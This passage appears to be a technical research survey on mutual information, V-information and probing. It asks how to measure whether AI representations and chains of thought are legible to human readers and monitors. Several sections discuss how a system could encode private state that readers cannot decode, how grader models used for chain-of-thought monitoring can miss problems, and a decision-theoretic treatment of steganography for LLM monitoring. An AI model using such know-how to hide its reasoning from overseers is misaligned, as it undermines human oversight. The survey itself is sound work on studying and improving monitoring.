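These experiments may show only that the estimators are poor, but there are limits to how much estimators can improve. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that computes a lower bound from N samples and is correct with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. With at least 96% probability, its result will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats. A million samples can therefore certify only about 33 nats, and certifying 100 nats would take roughly 4 × 10²⁰. Estimators without such a guarantee can give larger values, but Poole and colleagues found none with both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch small. InfoNCE's estimates are capped, and NWJ's have high variance. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational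 Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with the ideal critic, NWJ's variance is at least (e^I − 1)/n for mutual information I and n mismatched samples. For 10 nats and 128 samples, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats, which is more than the mutual information itself. They also tested whether estimates double when the data consist of two independent image pairs instead of one. The critic-based estimates mostly failed this test, and some hardly increased. Song and Ermon conclude that the success of these estimators may have little to do with optimising mutual information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) analyses the same weaknesses of InfoNCE and NWJ, and proposes measuring only the information that a restricted set of decoders can use.

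*Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a better estimator and tests whether it gives better features. The paper first shows that InfoNCE falls short of mutual information for any finite batch, even when the ceiling is high enough. If the true value is 2 bits, InfoNCE can reach at most 1.19 bits with K = 4 and 1.93 bits with K = 64. Part of the problem is that InfoNCE only compares candidates for the same v, so adding any function of v to the critic leaves the loss unchanged. Ryu and colleagues remove this freedom by adding the option that none of the K candidates is correct. Their version gave the most accurate estimates on data with known mutual information, including images and text.

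The improved estimator did not produce better features. Ryu and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and fitted linear classifiers to the features. Accuracy was 65.98% with InfoNCE and 65.74% with the improved estimator. This result alone does not show that mutual information is irrelevant, since an inaccurate estimate could still rank encoders correctly. The invertible encoders of 2019 are stronger evidence that it is, because they all had the same mutual information and so could not be ranked by it.

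Ryu and colleagues conclude that contrastive learning works by factorising the logarithm of p(u,v)/(p(u)p(v)). This ratio compares how often two inputs occur together with how often they would by chance, and the network must express its logarithm as an inner product of two feature vectors. This is close to the restricted-critic explanation, because the inner product determines the form the features must take. Ease of training seems to matter as well. When Ryu and colleagues replaced the logarithmic score with another that should in theory recover the same ratio, accuracy fell to 4.33%.

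*Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) reaches a similar view from theory. If two encoders map matched inputs to almost exactly the same point, the mutual information between their outputs is infinite, whether the outputs fill a two-dimensional surface or only a curve. Maximising mutual information therefore cannot explain why InfoNCE training produces the surface in the paper's example.

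### A linear classifier is not a person

Almost all of this evidence measures how useful features are to a linear classifier, which uses them very differently from how a person would. In the MNIST experiments, the classifier learned how to weight hundreds of numbers from all the labelled training images. A person looking at those numbers does not have the weights, and could not apply them by eye even if they did.

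People might rank the representations in the opposite order. They can often recognise a digit from the pixels of its top half, but the linear classifier did better after an encoder had replaced those pixels with 392 other numbers. Those numbers would probably look like noise to a person, though Tschannen and colleagues did not test this. The ranking can also change with the type of classifier. Tschannen and colleagues mention studies in which features improved results only marginally when the classifier was nonlinear.

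Poole and colleagues came closer to features that people would recognise. They used dSprites, a set of simple white shapes that vary in position, size and rotation. They considered information maximisation alone ineffective, so they added two penalties, one for dependence between features and one for giving similar images very different representations. Their network learned separate features for position and size, but not for rotation. They identified what each feature stood for by plotting it against the properties of the shapes, which is possible only when those properties are known.

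A bilinear critic is also indifferent to many changes that matter to people. If an invertible matrix A mixes the numbers in U, training can cancel the change by adjusting W, because

(Au)ᵀ W′ v = uᵀ W v when W′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ W.

Applying an invertible linear map to a representation doesn't change the best estimate a bilinear critic can achieve, because the critic can adjust its weights to compensate. A linear classifier can do the same. Suppose the robot's eight words are vectors with a 1 in one position and 0 in the other seven. Swapping the words' meanings only reorders the positions, which is an invertible linear map. All 40,320 codes therefore get the same best score from a bilinear critic, and a linear classifier trained on labelled examples can read every one of them perfectly, but a person with a dictionary can fully read only one.

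## What is V-information, and how does it count only what a decoder can use?

Mutual information assumes an ideal decoder. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues drop this assumption but keep most of the definition. They measure how much a forecaster can reduce log loss using a decoder chosen from a specified set, V, and call this predictive V-information, or V-information for short. This V is not one of the image views from the contrastive learning experiments.

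### Building the definition

Let X be the representation that a decoder sees and Y the target. The decoder family V contains the decoders that the observer may use. Each decoder f turns an input x into a probability distribution f[x] over Y. It also has a forecast f[∅] for when there is no input. Xu and colleagues define two entropies and take their difference:

H_V(Y) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

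I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

Each infimum is the lowest average loss that the decoders in V can reach or get arbitrarily close to. The best decoder without the input may differ from the best decoder with it.

The family must also satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any decoder in V can produce a forecast P, V must also contain a decoder that produces P whatever the input, and also when there is no input. This lets the observer ignore the input.

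Without optional ignorance, V-information can be negative. Suppose V contains only the visitor who trusts the wrong code for the hospital robot's light. With no light, this visitor would give each of the four rooms a probability of one quarter. I_V would then be −1.32 bits, the same as the lower bound for that decoder. The condition adds a decoder that always gives each room a probability of one quarter, which raises I_V to 0.

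Without optional ignorance, V-information could also be positive when X is irrelevant. Suppose the only decoder gives a fair coin a 90% chance of heads when it has no input and a 50% chance when it receives today's temperature. Its average loss falls from 1.74 bits to 1 bit, so the temperature would have 0.74 bits of V-information about the coin. Optional ignorance makes the 50% forecast available without the temperature, so both losses are 1 bit and the V-information is zero. Xu and colleagues prove that, under this condition, V-information is never negative and is zero whenever X and Y are independent.

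*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) points out that most neural networks satisfy the condition if training can adjust all their weights. Setting the weights on the input to zero makes a network ignore it. A single frozen reader usually fails the condition until someone adds the decoders that ignore the input.

V-information is closely related to the variational lower bound. Suppose V can forecast the true base rates of Y when there is no input. Then H_V(Y) = H(Y), and the identity behind the bound gives

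I_V(X→Y) = I(X;Y) − inf E[KL(p(y|X) ‖ f[X])].

V-information is then the highest value the variational lower bound can reach with a decoder from V. The KL term, which is an error when estimating mutual information, is here the part of the information that these decoders cannot use.

### From all decoders to linear ones

If V contains every possible decoder, the two losses are H(Y) and H(Y|X), so V-information equals mutual information.

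A much smaller family gives a familiar statistic. Suppose Y is a number and each decoder forecasts a Gaussian with variance ½, whose mean φ(x) is a linear function of x plus a constant. Its log loss in nats is

−ln f[x](y) = (y − φ(x))² + ½ ln π,

which is squared error plus a constant. Without the input, the best mean is the average of Y, and the squared error is Var(Y). With the input, the best decoder is an ordinary linear regression, which leaves an error of (1 − R²) Var(Y), where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. V-information is therefore R² Var(Y), or unnormalised R². If Y is a vector, the sum of its components' variances takes the place of Var(Y).

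This quantity depends on the units of Y, and it can exceed mutual information. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian with R² = 0.5 and Var(Y) = 100, their mutual information is about 0.35 nats, but the V-information is 50 nats. This happens because no decoder in V can predict how widely Y varies, so H_V(Y) is far above H(Y). If the decoders may also choose the variance, V-information falls to 0.35 nats, even though the family has grown. Enlarging the family can only lower the two entropies, but it can raise or lower the difference between them. *Data Checklist* (2024) describes usable information as less than mutual information for families of limited size. V-information can't exceed mutual information if the family can predict the base rates of Y, which classifiers with a few labels normally can.

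### One bit that a logistic decoder cannot use

Let A and B be independent fair bits, and let Y = A XOR B, which is 1 only when the bits differ. The representations (A, B) and (A, Y) can each be computed from the other, since B = A XOR Y. Both determine Y, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it.

Now let V be the logistic decoders, which forecast

P(Y = 1) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c.

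The margin is z when Y is 1 and −z when Y is 0, so the log loss is log₂(1 + e^(−margin)). With (A, B) as input, the margins are:

| A | B | Y | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −c |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −w₁ − w₂ − c |

The four margins add up to zero for any weights. The loss is a convex function of the margin, so by Jensen's inequality the average loss is at least the loss at the average margin, which is log₂(1 + e⁰) = 1 bit. That is also the loss without any input, so the logistic decoder gets 0 bits from (A, B).

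With (A, A XOR B) as input, the decoder can set w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2k and c = −k. The margin is then k in all four cases, so the loss is log₂(1 + e^(−k)). This is 0.45 bits for k = 1 and about 0.01 bits for k = 5. The loss approaches zero as k grows but never reaches it for finite k, so the infimum is zero and V-information is 1 bit.

The second representation is easier to use only for some targets. If the target is B, the logistic decoder can read it directly from (A, B), but it would have to compute an XOR to recover B from (A, A XOR B).

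| Target | Decoder family | Bits from (A, B) | Bits from (A, A XOR B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A XOR B | All decoders | 1 | 1 |
| A XOR B | Logistic | 0 | 1 |
| A XOR B | Logistic, with the product of the two inputs added | 1 | 1 |
| B | All decoders | 1 | 1 |
| B | Logistic | 1 | 0 |

V-information can therefore distinguish representations with equal mutual information, but only after someone chooses a target and a decoder family.

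### Computation can create usable information

Replacing (A, B) with (A, A XOR B) raised the logistic decoder's usable information from 0 to 1 bit through computation alone. Xu and colleagues give a more practical example with RSA, a public-key cipher. Suppose X is an encrypted text and Y is a label such as the text's topic. With unlimited computation, anyone who knows the public key can work out the plain text from the encrypted text, as well as the other way round. The two texts therefore have the same mutual information with the topic. But let V be a class of language-processing models and t the decryption algorithm. Then

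I_V(t(X)→Y) > I_V(X→Y) ≈ 0.

Xu and colleagues present this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* argues that nothing is violated, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is about wording. The inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and V-information doesn't obey it.

V-information obeys a weaker form of the data processing inequality. If, for every decoder f in V, V also contains the decoder that applies a transformation t and then f, then applying t to the input beforehand cannot raise V-information. Processing therefore helps only if it does something the decoders in V cannot do themselves. For example, applying a linear map first does not help logistic decoders, because they can include the map in their weights. Computing an XOR first can raise V-information, because logistic decoders cannot compute it from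 the original inputs.

### Direction matters

Mutual information is symmetric, but V-information from X to Y can differ greatly from V-information from Y to X. Modern cryptography relies on the assumption that one-way functions exist. A polynomial-time algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some power of the input's length, can compute such a function h, but no such algorithm can invert it. If V contains all polynomial-time decoders, then

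I_V(X→h(X)) ≫ I_V(h(X)→X).

A system could therefore compute a message from its private state with little effort while readers have no practical way to recover the state from the message.

Xu and colleagues used V-information to try to recover the order of frames in 20-frame videos of two moving digits. In one version, the digits followed deterministic rules, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, which therefore could not be used to order them. The team estimated the V-information between frames, with an image-generating network called PixelCNN++ as the decoder family, and linked the frames into the tree with the highest total V-information. This recovered the order of frames that were fewer than nine steps apart. When the movement was partly random, it recovered the whole order. V-information was generally lower between frames that were further apart in the video, because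 the network found it harder to predict one from the other.

### Estimating it from data

Researchers estimate V-information by training two models. Ethayarajh and colleagues fine-tune one on the inputs and their labels, and another on the same labels with an empty string as the input. The estimate is the difference between the two models' average log losses on held-out data.

Xu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a related estimate, Î_V, which uses the decoders that fit the sample best and measures their loss on that same sample. Suppose the log-likelihood ln f[x](y) always lies between −B and B. Then, for N samples and with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

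|I_V − Î_V| ≤ 4R_N + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N).

R_N is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely the family's log-likelihoods can match random plus and minus signs on N samples. The other term is easy to calculate. For B = 5 nats, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, it is

2 × 5 × √(2 × 2.996/10,000) ≈ 0.245 nats,

or about 0.35 bits. The bound then holds with a probability of at least 90%. An error of this size matters if the target carries only one bit. A hundred times as many samples would reduce it to a tenth.

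The complexity term is added to this. It typically also shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, but for a network flexible enough to memorise thousands of random labels, it can be so large that the bound guarantees nothing. The limit on log-likelihoods also restricts the decoder family. With B = 5, no decoder may assign any outcome a probability below about 0.7%, although the logistic decoder in the XOR example loses only about 0.01 bits as a result.

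McAllester and Stratos showed that guaranteeing an estimate of mutual information is impractical when the value is large. V-information is easier to estimate because it leaves out information that only more complex decoders could extract.

The bound also assumes that training finds the best decoder in the family. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) warn in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that this is not guaranteed for large language models. If the model given the input is not optimal, the estimate tends to be too low.

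Overfitting has a similar effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. After ten passes through the data, the estimates of V-information were at their lowest, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models gave the right labels lower probability well before they started predicting wrong ones.

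Even a perfect estimate of V-information describes the best decoder in the family, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) compares two systems that both have one bit of V-information relative to the same family, though one is always right and the other is wrong half the time. A visitor who could learn the robot's code but hasn't yet is like the second system.

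### Information beyond a baseline

Researchers often study a network by training a probe, a decoder that predicts some property from the network's activations. To judge the result, they may subtract the score of a probe trained on a simpler baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show how this can mislead. Suppose a representation contains a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. It will score worse than the word alone, because ambiguity is rare, even though it supplies exactly what the word lacks. They therefore give the baseline C to both probes and measure

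I_V(X→Y | C) = H_V(Y|C) − H_V(Y|C, X).

They applied this to ELMo, a language model with two contextual layers, using linear probes. For broad parts of speech, subtracting the baseline's score gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while the conditional measure gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was therefore information that the word already supplied. Others have applied conditional V-information to written explanations. *Measuring Adversarial Datasets* (2023) describes REV, a metric of how much new information about a label an explanation adds to what the input or the label already provides.

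### Scoring single examples

V-information is an average, so it can hide individual failures. Ethayarajh and colleagues define pointwise V-information for a single input x and its label y:

PVI(x→y) = −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).

Here g is the best decoder without the input and g′ the best decoder with it. For a label with a base rate of one half, the score is 0.85 bits if g′ gives the label a probability of 0.9, and −2.32 bits if g′ gives it 0.1. V-information is the average score over all examples, and it cannot be negative even though individual scores can.

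Negative scores can help identify faulty data. CoLA is a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One of them, "Cynthia chewed", is labelled "ungrammatical" and scored −3.51 bits, which means the model gave that label about one eleventh of the probability it would have given without seeing the sentence. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that some of the lowest-scoring sentences had the wrong label.

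The scores depend on the model and the distribution of the data. Different models' scores had correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) cites work that uses pointwise scores to assess explanations, and reports that the scores follow the expected flow of information in good chains of reasoning.

### Other ways to limit the observer

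V-information doesn't count the effort of learning a decoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) includes it by counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. Hewitt and colleagues explain that this total also covers the description of the probe. For the robot's eight-word code, the total would include the 15.3 bits needed to specify the table of meanings, which V-information ignores if V already contains every table.

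*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also counts the length of the decoder and limits its running time. Among programs that run within a given time, it chooses the one that minimises program length plus expected log loss on the data. The program's length is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure a limited observer can learn. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer cannot predict. For example, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost completely random to any polynomial-time observer, so its time-bounded entropy is nearly maximal and its epiplexity is close to constant. Epiplexity mainly describes a body of data, but the paper also defines a conditional version for predicting Y from X. A message that was easy to learn to read would have a short program and a low remaining loss.

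Sliced mutual information instead limits what the observer sees. It averages the mutual information between random one-dimensional projections of the variables, and *Sliced Mutual Information* (2021) shows that it never exceeds ordinary mutual information. It would not distinguish the two XOR codes, though, because almost every projection of (A, B) onto a line keeps the four combinations distinct, so the projection still determines Y and both codes score 1 bit. *Curse of Slicing* (Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the measure saturates easily, favours redundancy over informative content and sometimes performs worse than a simple correlation coefficient.

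### Should a probe be as strong as possible?

Restricting the decoder is controversial. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a probe should estimate the full mutual information between a representation and a property. A probe's log loss gives a variational lower bound on this quantity, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex. Others worry that a strong probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the representation encodes, but Pimentel and colleagues reply that the two are the same in terms of information.

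BERT, a widely used language model, turns each word in a sentence into a vector that depends on the whole sentence. If it never produces the same vector twice, which they consider a mild assumption, the sentence can be recovered from the vectors, so the vectors have exactly the same mutual information with any grammatical property as the sentence itself. They accept that researchers using a perfect probe would therefore learn about the language but nothing about BERT.

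Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. The estimated mutual information was higher for BERT in only five languages. It was lower in the other six, with the largest gap in Turkish, at 4.2% of the total uncertainty. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, because its vectors determine the word and therefore the word's fastText vector. They attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited data. So even their strongest probes measured what a particular kind of decoder could extract after a particular amount of training.

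Hewitt and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same theorem, that the goal of probing is not to estimate mutual information. They point out that giving every sentence a unique integer would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, yet BERT's vectors are more useful. V-information relative to a simple family of decoders can measure this difference.

The two sides are answering different questions. To find out whether a message contains any trace of a private state, an auditor needs the strongest decoder available, because a weak one may miss it. On three data sets, Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from one class of neural networks, and found that other classes could usually extract more of it. To find out whether a particular reader can use a message, however, an auditor needs a decoder with that reader's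 limits, because a stronger one would extract information that the reader cannot.

Pimentel and colleagues concede that some representations make information easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define this ease rigorously. They claim nobody had tried, with Xu and colleagues as a possible exception. They also object that the number of layers in a network is a poor measure of its simplicity, because even a single hidden layer can represent any function on a bounded range of inputs if it has enough units. V-information leaves this objection open. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct family V. They treat V as a hypothesis about how a representation encodes a property, and recommend choosing it for reasons outside the theory. For human-decodability, those reasons have to come from evidence about what people can work out from a representation.

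## Which decoders stand for a human reader?

Restricting the decoders does not guarantee that V-information is higher for readable codes. With some decoder families, re-encoding leaves V-information unchanged, just as it leaves mutual information unchanged.

### Families that absorb a re-encoding

Let T be an invertible re-encoding. Put T in front of every decoder f in V, so that each one first computes T(x) and then applies f, and leave the forecasts without input as they are. Call the resulting family V∘T. If V∘T contains the same decoders as V, then

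H_V(Y|T(X)) = inf_{f∈V} E[−log₂ f[T(X)](Y)] = inf_{g∈V∘T} E[−log₂ g[X](Y)] = H_V(Y|X),

I_V(T(X)→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T(X)) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) = I_V(X→Y).

These two lines derive the result from the definitions in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, which does not list it among the elementary properties of V-information.

Linear decoders and the bilinear critic can both compensate for any invertible linear mixing of a representation's coordinates by adjusting their weights. Suppose the hospital robot shows its battery level b and the urgency u of its errand on two dials, and someone rewires the dials to show (b + u)/√2 and (b − u)/√2. Linear decoders get the same V-information about the battery from either pair of dials, but a porter who still reads the first dial as the battery level now gets it wrong.

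Adding hidden layers to a decoder does not make it a better stand-in for a human reader. A fully connected network, in which every first-layer unit receives every input, can undo an invertible linear map of its input by changing its first-layer weights. A fixed shuffle of an image's pixels is one such map, so it leaves V-information unchanged for these networks, but a person looking at a shuffled handwritten digit sees only speckle.

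With unrestricted lookup tables, V-information is the same for every codebook. If V contains every table that assigns a forecast to each of the robot's eight words, permuting the words turns each table into another table in V, so all 40,320 codes have 3 bits of V-information, the same as their mutual information. A language model whose weights are all trainable has a similar problem, because its first layer is a table with a vector for each word, and swapping two words only swaps two rows. In practice, the model starts out trained on ordinary English and then trains on limited data, so the estimated V-information would probably be lower for an unfamiliar code. But the estimate would be lower because training had failed to find the best decoder in V, which is the one that defines V-information.

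For V-information to favour readable codes over private ones, V therefore has to leave out the decoders that can read the private ones.

### What readers can use now and what they could learn

Finding the best decoder in V requires fitting, which normally requires examples labelled with the true private state. A person who meets a representation for the first time has had no such training, so their decoder is the one they acquired through language and experience.

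Suppose a reader who knows English sees one of the robot's eight words and gives a probability of 0.93 to its dictionary meaning and 0.01 to each of the other seven states. Without the word, they would give each state a probability of one eighth, for a loss of 3 bits. If the robot uses the dictionary code, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.93, about 0.10 bits, so the reader gains 2.90 bits. If no word has its dictionary meaning, the loss rises to −log₂ 0.01, about 6.64 bits, which is 3.64 bits worse than having no message. For a reader who knows to ignore the message, the loss stays at 3 bits.

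| Words with their dictionary meaning | Reader trusts the dictionary (bits) | Same reader, but knows when to ignore the message (bits) | Reader has learned the code (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 3 |
| 4 | −0.37 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2.83 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | −3.64 | 0 | 3 |

The trusting reader benefits only if at least five words have their dictionary meaning, as they do in 141 of the 40,320 codes. With a code drawn at random, this reader loses 2.83 bits on average. A more cautious reader, who gives the dictionary meaning a probability of 0.3 and each other state 0.1, loses only 0.32 bits when no word has its dictionary meaning, but gains only 1.26 bits from the dictionary code.

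The third column is the V-information for a family that contains the dictionary decoder and the constant forecasts that optional ignorance requires. The zeros in it apply only if the reader knows when the dictionary has stopped working. If people cannot tell that a code is misleading, −3.64 describes their situation better than 0.

A reader can also achieve the results in the last column by seeing the true state afterwards. A person who follows the robot and notes each word and destination needs about 14 trips on average to work out all eight meanings, the last by elimination. For a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the average is about 6,500 trips. Anyone who claims that people can read a representation therefore needs to say how much practice those people have had.

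In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared untrained and trained decoders on the same text to find out whether a reader can tell which steps in a chain of thought matter. They measured a step's importance by restarting the model 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it, and recording how much the probability of the model's original final answer changed. In one geometry problem, two steps both began with a remark that there might be an error, and they looked equally important. The first left the probability unchanged, but the second, which uncovered a sign error, raised it from about 52% to 94%.

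Du and colleagues then asked four language models to rate the steps, and fine-tuned the same models on measured values. They scored how well each model ranked the consequential steps, on a scale where a random ranking gets about 0.02 and measurement noise limits a perfect reader to about 0.6. Without fine-tuning, the best model scored about a ninth of this limit. The fine-tuned models reached 0.28 to 0.30 when the chain of thought led to a wrong answer, but only 0.065 to 0.10 when it led to a correct one.

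Fine-tuning thus let the models use information they had not used when simply asked, so a readability score based on the fine-tuned models would assume that an ordinary reader has had the same training. The results for wrong answers may also overstate how well the fine-tuned models identify consequential steps. Du and colleagues note that the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. For correct solutions, they suggest that the text contains little usable information about which steps matter. The reasoning came from a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model, and Du and colleagues did not test people.

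### Linear probes and frozen language models

Researchers often use linear probes because they are simple, but simplicity for a computer differs from simplicity for a person. A linear probe is too strong a stand-in for a human reader because it applies weights learned from labelled examples, which a person does not have, and too weak because it cannot compute even an XOR, a rule a person could learn from one sentence. Hewitt and colleagues show how to express probing within Xu and colleagues' definition of V-information, which gives the probe's score a precise meaning but does not make the probe any more like a human reader.

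A frozen language model is a better candidate for text. Its weights already associate words with their usual meanings, and training the encoder cannot change them. If V contains only this model and the constant forecasts, V∘T will usually differ from V, so exchanging the meanings of words lowers the score. The model may still learn the code if its prompt includes examples of messages with their true states, as a person would from following the robot. The prompt should therefore contain no more examples than the intended human readers would have.

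Even without examples, such a model can be a stronger decoder than the reader. It may be able to process dozens of languages, decode Base64 or use specialist facts that the reader has never learned. It can also be a weaker one, for example if it loses track of a long argument that an expert could follow, or if a badly worded prompt doesn't elicit its full ability. So neither a high score nor a low one establishes whether people can read the text.

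### Grading legibility and coverage

Researchers can ask a model how well a person would follow a text, instead of measuring how much the model gains from it. Emmons and colleagues do this with their scales for legibility and coverage. Their grader instructions include several short solutions, each with the scores it deserves, to the problem of finding the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs of 3 and 4.

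| Chain of thought | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Names Pythagoras' theorem and shows every step | 4 | 4 |
| Shows the arithmetic without naming the theorem | 4 | 3 |
| Only says that it must compute the square root of 25 | 4 | 2 |
| Describes a lake where clouds are shaped like the numbers | 2 | 2 |
| Shows every step, then rejects the result for a false theorem that gives 2.92 | 4 | 4 |

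The model answers 5 in every case. The last example gets full marks because it contains all the necessary reasoning and people can follow it. But a person who read to the end and believed the text would predict 2.92. The scales are meant to detect missing or unreadable reasoning, and Emmons and colleagues leave contradictions between the reasoning and the answer to a separate evaluation. A text can therefore score high on both scales and still mislead people about the answer.

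Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers to difficult problems. They choose difficult problems so that the model needs its chain of thought, and they exclude wrong answers so that its confusion about problems it cannot solve does not lower the scores. This makes sense for tracking one model's habits over time, but it leaves out failed attempts, which people may particularly want to understand.

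The grader can be too strong to stand for a human reader. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that its ability implicitly determines which steps a chain of thought may skip and still get full marks for coverage. It may therefore give full marks to a proof that skips a step a student would need. The grader can also be too strict. It gives an English chain of thought zero for legibility if the question was in Chinese, even if the user reads both languages. This rule is deliberate, because a monitor should flag an unexpected change of language.

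Emmons and colleagues checked the grader on altered versions of one chemistry solution, revising its instructions until its scores matched their own. They then tested it on a larger set of texts that they had damaged automatically. These tests show that the grader detects damage, but neither compared its scores with those of a panel of human readers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader produced similar trends, though the legibility score of one model, Qwen3 235B, fell from 97.3% to 93.6%. Both graders are Google models, so they may miss the same problems. Emmons and colleagues advise against training on the scores, because models might learn to score well without becoming easier to read.

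*CLORE* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, averages the estimates of three graders from different companies to reduce individual bias. This helps with errors that differ between graders, but not with errors they share, such as rating a technical passage as easier to read than people would. Definitions of legibility also vary between papers. CLORE's graders estimate how much of a text is "illegible or task-irrelevant", so a clear digression worsens the text's score, though it could still be fully legible on the scale of Emmons and colleagues.

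### How well do graders agree with people?

Several studies from 2025 compare model graders with people, though mostly on questions other than whether a person could follow a chain of thought. The closest, *Readability Reconsidered* (2025), compares readability measures with human judgements on five data sets. Three versions of a model grader were among the best measures on average, though none was best on every data set. Their rank correlations with human judgements ranged from 0.43 to 0.73, ignoring sign, compared with 0.07 to 0.56 for a traditional readability formula. Even a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation in the human rankings unexplained.

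For chains of thought, models' grades seem to agree better with people's on questions with a definite answer. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) compared a model's grades with 120 expert annotations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 for factual correctness and 0.83 for logical consistency, but 0.62 for whether the reasoning was well organised, the question closest to readability. These figures may be slightly high, because the graders used were the ones that agreed best with people out of three candidates.

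*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found a similar contrast when it checked a model's grading against 400 human annotations. Agreement was 0.88 for grading answers to benchmark questions, but between 0.45 and 0.52 for grading the quality of a set of categories for reasoning steps. Most of the disagreement was in ambiguous categories.

The choice of grader model also matters. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two groups of Korean lawyers reviewed a model's reasoning on 44 problems, checking which legal issues it had mentioned and whether it had resolved them correctly. As graders, strong models agreed with the lawyers to a significant degree, but weaker open models agreed much less. Like the coverage scale, this task involves judging what a text contains, but the grader works from a list of issues prepared in advance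 and does not have to guess what a reader would find obvious.

These comparisons give some support to using graders to detect missing content, but less to using them to judge how easily people can follow the text. Outsiders also have few opportunities to check graders on the newest models. Emmons and colleagues could evaluate only models whose unsummarised reasoning they could access. Davies and Bearman want developers to give third parties this access and to disclose four indicators: the naturalness and faithfulness of chains of thought, and the detection and uplift achieved by monitoring them. Their audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

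### Testing people

Testing people avoids the need for a stand-in, but the result depends on what the experiment asks them to do. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) recruited 100 people online and showed them five questions about events in time, each with an answer and a chain of thought. One group of 25 saw DeepSeek R1's original reasoning. The other three groups saw summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, or correct reasoning from a simple algorithm. On five-point scales for qualities such as comprehensibility and predictability, R1's reasoning averaged about 3.4, the lowest of the four, while the algorithm's scored between 4.5 and 4.9. R1's reasoning also required the most mental effort.

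Bhambri and colleagues trained four smaller language models on the same kinds of text. Three of the four gave their most accurate answers after training on R1's reasoning, while the algorithm's clear and correct reasoning was among the worst training material. So a text that is useful for training a model can be the hardest for people to follow.

In contrast to these ratings, Emmons and colleagues' grader gave DeepSeek R1 99.2% for legibility. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the problems were different and the grader doesn't deduct marks for long-windedness, which may have annoyed the participants. But they show that a text can be nearly perfect on one definition of readability and mediocre on another.

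Ratings are also limited because people may feel they understand a text and still be wrong about it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) uses a stricter test, in which participants get credit only for correct answers. It gives 80 participants 50 multiple-choice questions about models' reasoning. For each question, they see four earlier steps and must pick the one whose removal would have changed a later step. They also see what the model wrote when that step was missing. Guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

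Human subjects can also be better or worse at decoding than the intended readers. Specialists may fill in steps that the intended readers couldn't, while hurried online participants may miss what a professional auditor would find in an hour. Participants who learn the right answer after each question may acquire a code that other people don't know. People also find it hard to state probabilities, and anyone who once gives a probability of zero to something that happens has an infinite log loss, however good their other forecasts were.

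### Scoring decisions instead of probabilities

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) replace log loss with any measure of decision quality. They note that comparisons of different models' probabilities are unreliable and hard to interpret, and that people overseeing AI systems often care about accuracy or another practical result instead.

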